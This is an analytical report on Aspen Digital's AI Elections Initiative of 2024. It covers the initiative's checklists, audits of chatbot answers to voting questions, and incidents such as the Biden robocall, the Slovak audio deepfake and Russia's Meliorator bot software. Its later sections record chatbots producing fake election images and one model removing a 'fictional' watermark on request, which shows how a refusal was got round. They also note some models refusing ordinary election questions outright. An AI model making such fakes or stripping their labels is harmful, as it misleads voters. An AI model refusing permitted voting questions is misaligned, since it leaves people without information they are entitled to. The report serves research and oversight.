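# Aspen Digital's AI Elections Initiative and the 2024 Elections

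## What the initiative was and whom it brought together

The AI Elections Initiative was a project to prepare the United States for the misuse of artificial intelligence in the November 2024 elections. Aspen Digital, the technology and information program of the Washington-based nonprofit Aspen Institute, launched it on 5 January 2024. Over the year its staff held meetings for election officials, technology companies, journalists and civil society groups, and in June they published three checklists of advice. In a later recap, they concluded that the worst cases had not happened at scale.

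The worry was about generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. ChatGPT had made such systems familiar from late 2022, and the 2024 US presidential election was the first since then. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually disguised effort to sway public opinion. Aspen Digital called such operations "language-based" when they targeted speakers of a particular language. Hyperlocal voter suppression is the use of false information about voting to keep people in one place or community from voting, such as a text message telling one neighbourhood that its polling place has closed. The liar's dividend is a politician's ability to dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that fakes exist.

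States, counties and municipalities run American elections, with no national body in charge. In most states, a secretary of state is the senior election official. The Federal Election Commission regulates campaign money. One of its commissioners, Dara Lindenbaum, said in March 2024 that even if the commission could act on deepfakes, it could address only cases in which one candidate misrepresents another. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises state and local officials on security but does not direct them. Josh Lawson, who led the initiative, told Peabody in *Preparing for the AI Election Impact* that the technology side is just as scattered, with new companies constantly arriving and nobody setting policy for all of them.

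Aspen Digital lists Lawson as a former chief elections counsel for North Carolina and a former head of electoral and emerging risk at Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. Vivian Schiller, Aspen Digital's executive director, had been chief executive of the US public broadcaster NPR and head of news at Twitter. Tom Latkowski, a program associate, wrote the first newsletter and, with Schiller, the recap. Aspen Digital thanked eight funders on the project's website: the Packard, MacArthur, Skoll, Patrick J. McGovern and Pritzker family foundations, the philanthropic network Stand Together, the investor Arjun Gupta, and Laura and Gary Lauder.

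### The diagnosis of January 2024

Before the launch, the staff interviewed more than 60 people from the technology industry, election administration, the media, civil society and universities. Aspen Digital's *Launching the A.I. Elections Initiative* (2024) presented nine risks on the strength of those conversations. Four describe the condition of the country:

- Groups with relevant expertise were not communicating enough, and their incentives did not match.
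- Some communities would fall for misleading AI content, while others would stop trusting genuine information.
- Some platforms had cut the staff who police abuse, and closed messaging services might carry much of the AI content.
- Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive rules before the election, and state rules varied.

The other five describe what AI adds:

- Fakes had become hard to recognise, for software as well as for people.
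- AI systems could produce and spread large quantities of content quickly and cheaply.
- Senders could fit a message to a language group, a psychological profile, a neighbourhood or a single person.
- Automated harassment could hit election officials and civic leaders.
- AI-written code could worsen the malware threat to election systems.

Interviews are a good way to build such a list. A county official knows which rumours have kept voters at home before, an engineer knows what a voice-cloning tool can do, and together they can describe a harm that neither would have thought of alone. But they cannot establish how often that harm occurs. That requires counting cases and dividing by a total, for instance to find the share of political posts that are deepfakes. Sixty experts who have read about the same few incidents do not provide sixty independent observations, and people whose job is to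 guard elections against attack will naturally name attacks. Aspen Digital did not rank the nine risks in the post or report how many interviewees had raised each one.

The claim about silos is better supported, since interviewees can report first-hand whom they talk to. Even so, the evidence from 2024 is mixed. The agenda for the February conference of the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) lists a closed session between state communications staff and representatives of Google, Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube. But community leaders who met technology executives at Aspen Digital's August roundtable called the companies' procedures opaque, and the executives acknowledged that they often gave out their direct contact details so that people could get around those procedures. State governments therefore had channels to the large platforms, while local and minority groups seem to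 have had much poorer ones. Aspen Digital's work is bringing people together, so finding a shortage of contact also suited it.

### Miami and Washington

The first meeting took place in Miami in January, alongside a conference of the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism. Latkowski (2024), in *Inaugural A.I. Elections Newsletter*, put the attendance at 100, from civil society groups, universities and foundations. The meeting aimed to separate realistic misuse of AI from the far-fetched kind that dominated public discussion. Anya Schiffrin, a Columbia University professor who attended, later called it a wake-up call and especially remembered warnings about audio deepfakes and about the risky period while officials count votes. According to Aspen Digital's recap, the meeting also produced the initiative's three areas of concern: hyperlocal voter suppression, language-based influence operations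 and deepfaked public figures. These areas did not include malware or harassment of officials, which were both among the original nine risks.

On 8 February, Schiller and Adriana Stephan, an election security analyst at CISA, led a 90-minute workshop on reducing AI-related risks in election administration at the secretaries of state's winter conference in Washington. Latkowski reported around 250 attendees. This became "over 250 election officials" in the recap, but the agenda also lists a reception for corporate affiliates, so some attendees may not have been officials.

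### The Columbia forum

Aspen Digital and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the largest public event, an afternoon of panels in New York, on 28 March. The fullest sources are Aspen Digital's machine-generated transcript (2024) and the host institute's summary, *IGP and Aspen Digital Summit Addresses Threat of AI on Global Elections* (2024).

Hillary Clinton, the former secretary of state, set the tone when she said, "Anybody who's not worried is not paying attention." She added that people were already planning to interfere with elections in the United States and abroad. She cited her own experience in 2016, when Russian operatives used thousands of social media accounts to spread fabricated stories about her, and called that effort primitive compared with what AI now allowed. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes her remark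 as an example of the early alarm. The remark is hard to judge as a forecast because somebody was almost certainly planning interference, and it left open whether AI would make that interference work.

Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, said propagandists used to be restrained because an inflammatory message sent to everybody wins over some people but repels others. With AI, he said, a sender can write a different message for each recipient, under the name of someone the recipient trusts, and nobody else sees it. Chertoff expected attackers to try to discredit the election as a whole, which he thought more dangerous than an effort to help one candidate.

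Clint Watts gave a less alarmed account. He led Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, where a team of 30 tracked Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations in 15 languages. For nine months the team had looked specifically for uses of AI. He said Russian actors had recently had the most success by putting a real news organisation's logo on a picture. Deepfake videos had achieved little, because when they are shown in public, some viewer soon finds the original footage.

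Audio worried Watts more than video. Cloning a voice takes less data than faking a video, so forgers can do it to many more people. Viewers can also compare a video with how they know the person walks and talks, whereas listeners have few such clues and tend to blame anything odd on a bad phone line. He thought the most dangerous recordings were those that mix a little fabrication into genuine material and reach people privately, when nobody is there to contradict them. He thought a fake of a presidential candidate would probably not change the world, but one involving someone at a local election site might, since people judge fakes badly when they do not know the target. David Agranovich of Meta had seen states mostly use crude edits and recycled footage, while scammers and spammers used AI. He advised watching the scammers and spammers for what states might adopt next.

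Ethan Tu described AI as a detective's tool. His research institute, Taiwan AI Labs, uses it to find accounts that appear together, post the same stories and do not belong to real people. Before Taiwan's presidential election in January, the institute saw such accounts working across Facebook, X and TikTok, along with many short videos that repeated one narrative with different backgrounds and voices. Activity rose after political events, including President Biden's statement that the US would defend Taiwan. Asked whether China was the source, Tu said the accounts pushed the same narratives as Chinese state-affiliated media and stressed China's military strength. This is weaker evidence than a trace of who ran the accounts, and Tu did not say how many of the videos AI had generated. A panellist who had studied Argentina's 2023 election found no clear sign of foreign interference there, and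 the online movement behind the winner, Javier Milei, looked largely organic.

The speakers disagreed most about remedies. Maria Ressa, the Nobel laureate who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler, wanted to abolish Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and Clinton agreed. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wanted to limit the law's protections. Věra Jourová of the European Commission described the European approach, which treats what is illegal offline as illegal online and relies on agreements with platforms to remove or label deepfakes. Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, favoured criminal penalties for deliberate deception with AI, mandatory disclaimers, and "voter confidence councils" of local leaders whom voters already trust. Agranovich and Anna Makanju of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, emphasised technical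 marks that identify AI-made content wherever it appears.

A speaker from GLOBSEC, a think tank founded in Slovakia, warned that a company outside the Western agreements could make a fake without such marks, and someone could release it 24 hours before the vote. Marking AI content also would not have stopped the technique that Watts had found most effective, which needed no AI. Tu said Taiwan had tried to regulate platforms but failed because opponents saw a threat to free speech. His institute therefore exposes coordinated manipulation and leaves aside disputes over what is true. Schmidt complained that years of discussion about online safety had not produced solutions that companies could implement, and he asked for rules specific enough for an engineer to carry out.

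Schiller thought the country could cope. In Aspen Digital's report on the day, *A.I. Election Threat is Significant* (2024), subtitled "Not Insurmountable", she presented the response to AI as part of an American tradition of adapting democratically to new technologies. But she said at the forum that her greatest fear was that people would stop believing any evidence, even if nobody had fooled them.

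### From April to October

The next meeting was private. Aspen Digital's *AI Elections Newsletter* for April announced a day of briefings on 25 April in Los Altos, California, co-hosted by the investor Reid Hoffman, for technology professionals whose products would shape what voters saw. The confirmed speakers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Cait Conley of CISA, and the secretaries of state of Kansas, a Republican, and Nevada, a Democrat. The same newsletter reports a gathering of screenwriters to work on public messages about AI incidents. The Aspen Institute's *Data, Democracy, and Decisions* (2024) records that Lawson moderated an online session on 1 May for another Aspen Digital group, the Tech Accountability Coalition.

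In August more than 30 people from technology companies, government, election administration and civil rights groups met in Washington to discuss voting in marginalised communities. They worked through scenarios for the weeks before election day and for certification, when officials formally confirm the results. Aspen Digital (2024) reported that participants expected false voting instructions in images, calls and foreign-language message groups, and feared deepfakes of riots at polling places or of election workers committing fraud. They thought local contests were more exposed than national ones because so many local newspapers had closed. These were forecasts from people who knew the history of voter suppression, and the write-up contains no count of AI cases. Participants asked technology companies to provide a clear way to report problems and to include people from the affected communities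 in designing and testing products.

On 4 September, journalists attended a day of briefings on AI, election security and changes to certification procedures. The series ended with a one-hour webinar on 28 October about five moments between election day and the inauguration that officials, courts, legislatures and the media needed to prepare for.

### The Advisory Council and the results on record

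The checklists appeared under the name of the AI Elections Advisory Council, which had three co-chairs: Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; Klon Kitchen, a national security consultant; and Kim Wyman, a former secretary of state of Washington. Aspen Digital listed 33 other members. They included current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three of the initiative's funders, the Packard and McGovern foundations and Stand Together, also had current employees on the council, and a fourth funder, Arjun Gupta, was a member himself. The rest came mainly from universities, civil rights organisations and policy groups.

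Meta and X were missing from the list. Meta's absence is more striking because Watts saw the main danger in private settings and Meta owns WhatsApp, though Meta's Agranovich did speak at Columbia. The list also has no serving election official, although election administrators were one of the audiences for the checklists. Nor does it include any organisation devoted to a particular language community, although language-based operations were one of the three priorities.

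Evidence that the meetings changed anything is thin. Aspen Digital wrote in the recap that they "resulted in" the checklists, but this can be true only of the earlier meetings, because the roundtable, the press briefings and the webinar all came after June. It also credited "the encouragement of Aspen and others" for steps by technology companies, and cited an accord on deceptive election content that 20 firms signed in Munich in February, when the initiative was six weeks old. Latkowski wrote that the Miami session had supported later coordination among civil society groups, but gave no example. Aspen Digital did not name any election office, company or newsroom that had changed a procedure because of a meeting, either in the recap or in its newsletters of February, April and July.

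The recap ended with a promise to continue and mentioned the 2026 US midterm elections. Aspen Digital's last related event on record was a February 2025 follow-up to the August roundtable. In July 2026, four months before the midterms, the initiative's home page still described election resilience in general terms and did not mention the coming vote.

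## The three checklists and how well their advice holds up

Each of the three checklists addresses one concern from the Miami meeting. It begins with what AI changes, gives four or five examples of misuse, and lists measures for five audiences: news media and civil society, election administrators, social media companies, messaging services, and AI companies. All three threats existed before AI. Federal officials thought AI was more likely to worsen existing threats than to create new ones, according to Nextgov's *Use AI to fight AI-generated election threats, report recommends*.

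### Hyperlocal voter suppression

Aspen Digital's *Hyperlocal Voter Suppression* describes how AI can fill false messages about voting with local detail and hold a conversation with the recipient. The examples include a text message about a six-hour wait to vote at Peace Elementary, robocalls about road closures, a fake local news site claiming that voters need two IDs, and invented pictures of violence in a particular city.

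The measures against that text message would work roughly as follows:

- News media and civil society groups do most of their work beforehand. They warn people that false messages can be very specific and can arrive by text, and they tell people to act only on information from election offices and trusted news. A reporter who already knows somebody at the county office can check the claim quickly.
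- Election administrators have promoted early voting, so some recipients have already voted. On the day, they alert local news and community leaders, correct the claim on a website that they can update fast, and put a .gov link in any text they send.
- Social media companies become involved when people post screenshots of the message. They give the county a dedicated channel for reporting it and show the county's own posts higher in users' feeds.
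- Messaging services ban local voter suppression, encourage users to report such messages, and consider limits on how much a new account can send.
- AI companies watch for sudden bursts of requests for many versions of a message about polling places. If a voter asks a chatbot about the queue, it links to the election office.

The plan has two weak points. The county can't write the correction unless it knows how long the queue at Peace Elementary really is. Also, limits on new accounts suit an app such as WhatsApp better than ordinary texts, which go through phone carriers, and the council did not name carriers among its audiences.

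The council also warned social media companies that their existing tools might miss this kind of campaign, because many of those tools predict which posts will go viral. Suppose a platform sends a post to its reviewers once people have shared it 10,000 times. A false post about queues across a state gets 50,000 shares, so a reviewer sees it. Now suppose the sender asks an AI system for 500 versions, each naming a different polling place, and each gets 100 shares. The total is still 50,000, but no post comes near the threshold. If the platform lowers the threshold to 100, its reviewers get too many ordinary neighbourhood posts to check. The council suggested using AI to track a claim across different wordings. That would group the 500 posts, but some complaints about queues are true, and software cannot tell which ones without help from the county.

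The advice to use .gov addresses is sound, since anyone can register a domain name with "vote" in it. In January 2026, the security company Check Point counted about 1,300 new domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote", according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Many of these may be harmless. The advice to get verified social media accounts required more work from local offices. During the 2020 general election, only 9 percent of counties had a Twitter account and 2 percent had Instagram or TikTok, according to Brookings' *8 best practices for state election officials on AI* (2024).

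### Language-based influence operations

Voters may believe a claim more readily in their preferred language, and they may have few news outlets in that language to check it against. AI can now translate text and speech with suitable idioms and slang, which used to take attackers much more time and money. Aspen Digital's *Language-Based Influence Operations* lists these examples of misuse: joining a community's threads on messaging apps to steer discussion, dubbing short videos, taking over popular hashtags, and setting up new websites that offer news in the community's language.

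The council asked groups and newspapers serving these communities to warn their readers. It singled out speakers of Korean, Hindi, Tagalog, Vietnamese and Arabic, whom attackers had not previously prioritized. It advised election administrators to translate official material and keep in touch with community leaders throughout the election cycle. It asked social media companies to check whether their detection systems work in each language, and messaging services to show election notices in the user's own language. It also asked AI companies to consider safeguards when their systems detect high rates of translation requests. This is a poor signal because people routinely use chatbots to translate, and an election office translating its own notices would trigger the safeguards too.

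A better idea was to check that a chatbot gives the same answers about elections whatever language the question is in. A company that tests only in English could release a chatbot that gives this year's registration deadline in English and the last election's in Spanish. This can happen without an attack, and it misleads the people who have the fewest other places to look. Testers can ask the same questions in each language and grade every answer against the same official information, since two matching answers can both be wrong.

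### Deepfaked public figures

The last checklist, Aspen Digital's *Deepfaked Public Figures*, includes examples of a celebrity endorsing a minor candidate, a secretary of state apparently plotting to change vote totals, and a real speech edited to make the candidate seem unwell.

The council suggested that news media and civil society prepare the public and identify groups at particular risk, such as older voters, who may answer robocalls more often. Election administrators should have a plan for responding to fakes, such as one that shows a county official accepting an envelope of cash. Social media companies should label content that is probably synthetic, watch fringe forums where fakes may first appear, and share warning signs with one another and with government. Messaging services should have a crisis plan and form partnerships with news organisations. AI companies should block deceptive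 uses of public figures' faces or voices, for instance by refusing to alter pictures of them, and should give platforms and trusted partners a way to report fakes.

The council told civil society groups to avoid "spot-the-deepfake" campaigns. People taught to look for misshapen hands may trust a fake once image generators draw hands properly, and others may start to doubt genuine footage. The council preferred to have people ask whether something came from a real news site or an election office. Brookings recommended that at least some election staff learn to recognise deepfakes and cloned voices. This hardly conflicts with the council's advice, because a few trained employees with detection software are better equipped to identify fakes than a voter looking at a phone.

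The advice on supervisors' voices deals with fraud aimed at election offices. For example, a county administrator might get a call from someone who sounds like the state elections director and orders a change of procedure. Recognising the voice used to be a reasonable check, but now the office needs a rule that staff never act on a voice alone. The administrator could hang up and ring back on a number already on file. The rule costs almost nothing, but staff must agree on it in advance, because a caller who invents an emergency will press them to skip it.

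Arizona was preparing for fakes before the checklists existed. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona SOS Artificial Intelligence (AI) & Election Security Advisory Committee* describes a December 2023 exercise that showed county officials AI-made material. The advisory committee, whose members included Aspen's Latkowski and an OpenAI employee, recommended training and incident response plans.

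### How accurately chatbots answer voting questions

Researchers have tested the advice to AI companies more than any other part of the checklists. Early in 2024, a group at Columbia University asked five AI models questions such as where to find the nearest polling place. Participants rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful, PBS News reported.

OpenAI had by then promised one of the measures the council later recommended. Brookings noted in March 2024 that the company had arranged with the secretaries of state's association to refer ChatGPT users to the association's voting information site, CanIVote.org. But Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that none of the answers collected from OpenAI's GPT-4 in the Columbia test referred users to the site. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes a later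 test of 25 questions, in which 43 percent of English answers and 52 percent of Spanish ones contained inaccurate information.

By 2026, AI answers to voting questions were much better. Kevin Greene of Princeton University audited chatbots and Google's AI summaries by asking in English, Spanish and Chinese who is eligible to vote and when, where and how to do it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reported that accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95 percent. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in the other two languages, and some models refused to answer election questions at all.

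A stricter test produced lower figures. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, analyses 2,400 answers collected from six models in June 2026. The researchers asked 15 ordinary questions and five loaded ones for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers to the ordinary questions with official information. In English, 71 percent of those answers were both accurate and complete, against 55 percent in Spanish. Outdated or wrong answers made up 12 percent in English, which is not far from Greene's error rate, and 18 percent in Spanish. Most of the extra failures in Spanish were omissions, such as a missing deadline or an incomplete list of accepted IDs, which can still prevent someone from voting.

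The best model, GPT-5.5, gave complete and accurate answers to 89 percent of the English questions and 82 percent of the Spanish ones. Meta's Muse Spark did so for 61 and 38 percent, and twice gave the wrong date for election day. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the models would probably do better nationally. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer connections, which may lack the public versions' safeguards. Even so, every model did worse in Spanish, a gap the council had asked companies to check for. Neither audit covered Korean, Hindi, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Arabic, the languages the council had singled out.

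The council also asked for links to official sources, and these remained patchy. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries on common voter questions. The rate of factual errors fell from about 7 or 8 percent in autumn 2025 to zero in early 2026. But in the second round, which covered three states, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in only 39 percent of its answers. Google's summaries did so in 56 percent, before Google began replacing many of them with lists of links. ChatGPT mentioned the site 88 percent of the time when asked where to vote, so OpenAI clearly knows how to make it do this.

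Chatbots are also weak on local detail. West Virginia's secretary of state told ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) that a voter who asks about Harrison County without naming the state could get an answer for one of seven other states. It is unclear how many people get election information from AI. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, but States United cites another finding that 60 percent read the AI summaries above search results.

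### False claims, fake images and labels

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots between February and August 2026. In the first part, its researchers took false claims from the profiles and feeds of election deniers, posed as people who believed them, and pressed the chatbots to agree. None of the chatbots agreed, but half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center described the results to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

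De la Fuente and colleagues got a similar result with their loaded questions. The models refuted 91 percent of the false claims in English and 89 percent in Spanish. They attribute this partly to the many news reports and fact-checks about old fraud stories, and they caution that the result may not carry over to new or very local claims. The text about Peace Elementary is such a claim, and a chatbot would find no fact-check of it on election morning.

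The safeguards did badly in the second part of the Brennan test, which was about making fakes. Every tool produced some convincing false material, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark saying it was fictional, and refused to remove the mark, but a faster version removed it on request. These results show how easily a user can get round a refusal, but they don't directly test the council's advice about public figures, because the fakes were mostly of scenes and documents rather than well-known politicians.

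In October the researchers ran the image requests again. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) concluded that only one company had made real safety improvements. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that ChatGPT now answered election fraud requests with cartoons, but Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures.

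These changes matter for labelling. The council wanted platforms to tell users when content is probably synthetic, and suggested using information about a file's origin that is embedded in the file. Since August 2026 a California law has required AI companies to embed such information in the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. But Norden pointed out that the law does not require that one company's tool be able to read another company's mark. When the Brennan researchers showed chatbots AI-made images, most failed to identify them, even images they had produced themselves. Gemini was the exception after the law took effect. It read the embedded information and reported when that information was inconclusive. If detection is this hard for the companies' own products, the council was right not to expect it of voters. The Brennan tests do not measure whether a label changes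 what a voter believes.

Advance warnings may also do harm. *Don't Panic Yet*, the Knight Institute paper, suggests that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy. The council tried to avoid this by suggesting wording that told voters AI scammers "won't change your mind or keep you home this election". New Hampshire's secretary of state told ABC News that, since the fake Biden robocall there in 2024, officials had kept telling voters to rely on election offices for accurate information. He gave no measure of how voters respond.

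### What changed after 2024

Some help that AI companies could give came only later. Democracy Works, a nonprofit, gathers voting information from the jurisdictions responsible for it. According to States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), it planned to supply this information directly to the largest AI platforms for the 2026 midterms. That could fix outdated deadlines better than an instruction to add a link. De la Fuente and colleagues tested too early to capture the full effect of Democracy Works' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

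Federal support, by contrast, shrank. CISA used to train election officials and give them free security services, and it supported a centre where officials, companies and national security staff shared information about threats. Norden told Hendrix in August 2026 that the government had dismantled much of this over the previous year and a half, and that many election officials would no longer accept federal help because they did not trust it. People interviewed for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also described weakening cooperation between the federal government, states and industry. This makes the council's advice to share signs of influence operations with government harder to follow. Counties can still verify phone calls and update their websites without federal support, and Norden saw local offices working more closely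 with police, emergency services and state IT departments than before.

It also complicates the advice to send people to official sources. Many of the broken links in the Brennan test led to federal pages that the administration had taken down. Norden asked what chatbots should do if a formerly trusted agency publishes false information about elections. A .gov address shows who runs a site but doesn't guarantee that its contents are true. State and county election offices are safer places to send people because they run the elections.

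Contact with AI companies was also poor. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, the policy analyst Isabel Linzer and the political scientist Lia Merivaki presented research on election offices and AI at Georgetown University. Merivaki's survey of officials found that they worried most about inaccurate AI content and loss of public trust. Linzer described a sizable communication gap between officials and AI companies, and said that even offices with access to AI tools often lacked the time and skill to use them. Bode and Groome's summary does not give the survey's size, so the summary is better evidence of what officials worry about than of how many lack a company contact. But it fits Norden's impression that companies were offering some training, though not nearly enough. Democratic lawmakers accused social media and AI companies of "backsliding" on election safeguards (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats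 warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*).

### Advice that nobody had to follow

Every measure in the checklists was voluntary, and several of the companies receiving advice had employees on the council. This was reasonable in June 2024, because Congress was not going to pass a law before November, and advice about virality tools or bursts of similar requests is more useful when people who know such systems help write it. OpenAI's switch to cartoons suggests that voluntary action can work. The Munich Security Conference named company self-regulation as one of several reasons, along with legislation, that AI disinformation had a negligible impact in 2024.

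The weakness is that outsiders could not tell whether a company had complied. The council asked companies to make "appropriate investment" in safety teams and to "consider" limits on posting, with no amounts or dates. It did not ask them to publish test results. *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), a Los Angeles Times article by the people behind the Columbia test, had already argued that pledges were not enough and that companies should disclose their products' weaknesses and evidence of regular testing. The CanIVote.org promise shows why, since it took outside testers to notice that it was not working. By August 2026 Norden could no longer find the website for the companies' Munich promises, or any recent report on how they were keeping them.

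The checklists do not identify who proposed each measure, so readers cannot tell whether company members softened any of them. The missing reporting requirement is a more serious fault than the companies' presence on the council, because outside experts could have written the same vague wording, and company employees could have agreed to publish their error rates in English and Spanish.

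## Aspen's verdict on 2024 and the incidents behind it

Aspen Digital had spent the year preparing people for AI threats to the election. After the November vote, Latkowski and Schiller concluded in *The First AI Elections* that the worst cases had not happened, "at least, not at scale". People had used AI to mislead voters, but its impact was uneven and subtler than expected. Some observers called AI "the dog that didn't bark". Latkowski and Schiller thought this was not entirely true, because a few fakes had caused real trouble and one Russian operation had, in their view, used AI to significant effect. They expected AI's influence on elections to grow as fakes became cheaper and harder to detect and campaigns experimented more.

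The recap is undated but probably appeared in January 2025 or shortly before. Staff uploaded its thumbnail image that month, and Aspen Digital's website lists it beside Cavello's *AI Futures Worth Building* (2025), posted on 28 January. When the recap appeared, the main evidence against two of its claims was already public.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that the call used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey". It urged people to "save" their vote for November, as if voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in the general election. The caller ID falsely showed a number associated with a prominent New Hampshire Democrat.

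Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted ordering the call. He had hired a New Orleans street magician, who said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, according to Tuquero's *‘Not the AI election’* (2024), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. AI replaced the human impressionist, but Kramer still needed companies to place thousands of calls, as in an ordinary robocall. A civil suit backed by the League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, named three of those companies.

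The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, ruled on 8 February that AI-generated voices in robocalls were illegal. In September it fined Kramer $6 million, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The three companies settled the civil suit, and two of them acknowledged in a consent judgment that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", as the League of Women Voters reported.

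In an interview days after his role became public, Kramer denied that the call had suppressed turnout, noting that Biden had won by a wide margin as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024). Kramer had an interest in thinking so, and his argument is weak, because a candidate can win easily even if several hundred supporters don't vote. A proper test would compare turnout among the people on his call list with turnout among similar voters who were not on it. His acquittal doesn't show whether the call reduced turnout, because the jury only had to decide whether he had committed a crime.

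Latkowski and Schiller seem right that the call was isolated. Tuquero observed that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it, and Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, told her there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places. A second call on that scale would have been hard to hide because some of the thousands of recipients would have complained, though a call to 50 people might have escaped notice.

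### The Slovak recording

The recap's boldest claim is that a fake recording of a Slovak candidate went viral, "costing him the election". This happened in September 2023, so it isn't evidence about 2024, but Latkowski and Schiller used it to explain why people were worried when the year began.

The clip appeared two days before the parliamentary vote. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová. In the audio, according to the International Press Institute, Šimečka seemed to describe buying votes in Roma villages. Both denied it at once, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak media and politicians are supposed to stay silent in the 48 hours before polls open, which made the clip hard to debunk widely. In *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*, the security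 expert Bruce Schneier also points to a gap in Meta's rules, which prohibited faked video of people saying things they had not said, but not faked audio.

Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that tens of thousands of people heard the recording. Those who shared it included Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court with more than 10,000 followers on the messaging app Telegram. It is less clear who made the recording.

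Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine. The idea quickly spread that the recording had decided the result. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said in a subheading that a digitally altered video "swung" the election. Much of the speculation rested on polls, especially exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead.

Exit polls cannot support this idea, because pollsters ask people how they have just voted, and by then the clip had been circulating for two days. Any vote it changed would have shown up in the exit poll as well as in the count, so the gap between the two must have another cause. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that the gap arose because many Fico supporters distrusted pollsters and would not answer them. Polls taken before the clip appeared could in principle reveal a late shift, but if they missed the same voters,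 they too would have overstated Šimečka's support.

De Nadal and Jančárik list other reasons for Fico's victory. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010, many Slovaks had tired of supporting Ukraine, and only 18 percent trusted the government. More than half already believed false stories about election manipulation. Suspicious people are more likely to believe in vote-buying, but those who already thought the system was rigged may have been voting for Fico anyway.

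They call the idea that deepfakes swung the election reductive. But they did not measure the effect on votes, and they warn against dismissing it, because a clip's spread on Telegram is hard to track and prominent politicians shared this one. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the recording played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but concedes that its analysis is speculative for lack of data. The recording may have lost Šimečka some votes, but nobody has shown that it lost him the election, and Latkowski and Schiller should not have stated as fact that it did.

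### The image of Rumeen Farhana

Latkowski and Schiller's third example was from Bangladesh, where an AI-made picture of the opposition politician Rumeen Farhana in a bikini appeared on social media and she faced sexual harassment online. They did not say who made the picture or how many people saw it, and they did not claim that it affected votes.

Votes are a poor measure of this kind of harm, because in a conservative, majority-Muslim country the picture could humiliate Farhana whatever happened on election day. The picture is also the example that least fits the recap's judgement that these cases were "isolated rather than widespread". Partnership on AI's *Protecting Global Democracy in the Digital Age* names fake nude images of women candidates as one of the primary harms of generative AI in the 2024 elections. Before Brazil's municipal elections that year, such images of two women politicians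 appeared on a social media platform and on pornography sites. One of the women went to court, but the case moved too slowly to help.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, thinks such images probably deter women from politics. That is plausible but hard to measure, because researchers would have to find women who considered running for office and decided against it.

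### Meliorator

Latkowski and Schiller were referring to Meliorator when they wrote that "a more insidious use of AI was deployed to significant effect". People working with the Russian state broadcaster RT used this software to run fake accounts on X. American, Dutch and Canadian agencies described it on 9 July in the FBI advisory *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024).

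In a control panel tab labelled "souls", an operator chose a type of person, and the software filled in the remaining details, such as location, political views and biography, then registered the account. Under "thoughts", the operator chose what the accounts would do, such as post a video or like one another's posts. The software gave each account an internet address that matched its supposed home. X's identity check emailed a verification code to each account, but the email accounts were on the operators' own server, so the software could read the code and send it back.

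AI's part in this was limited. Accounts with full profiles had AI-generated photographs and did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. But according to the advisory, the accounts that looked most genuine had no ties to AI. The developers built them from data that a web crawler had collected.

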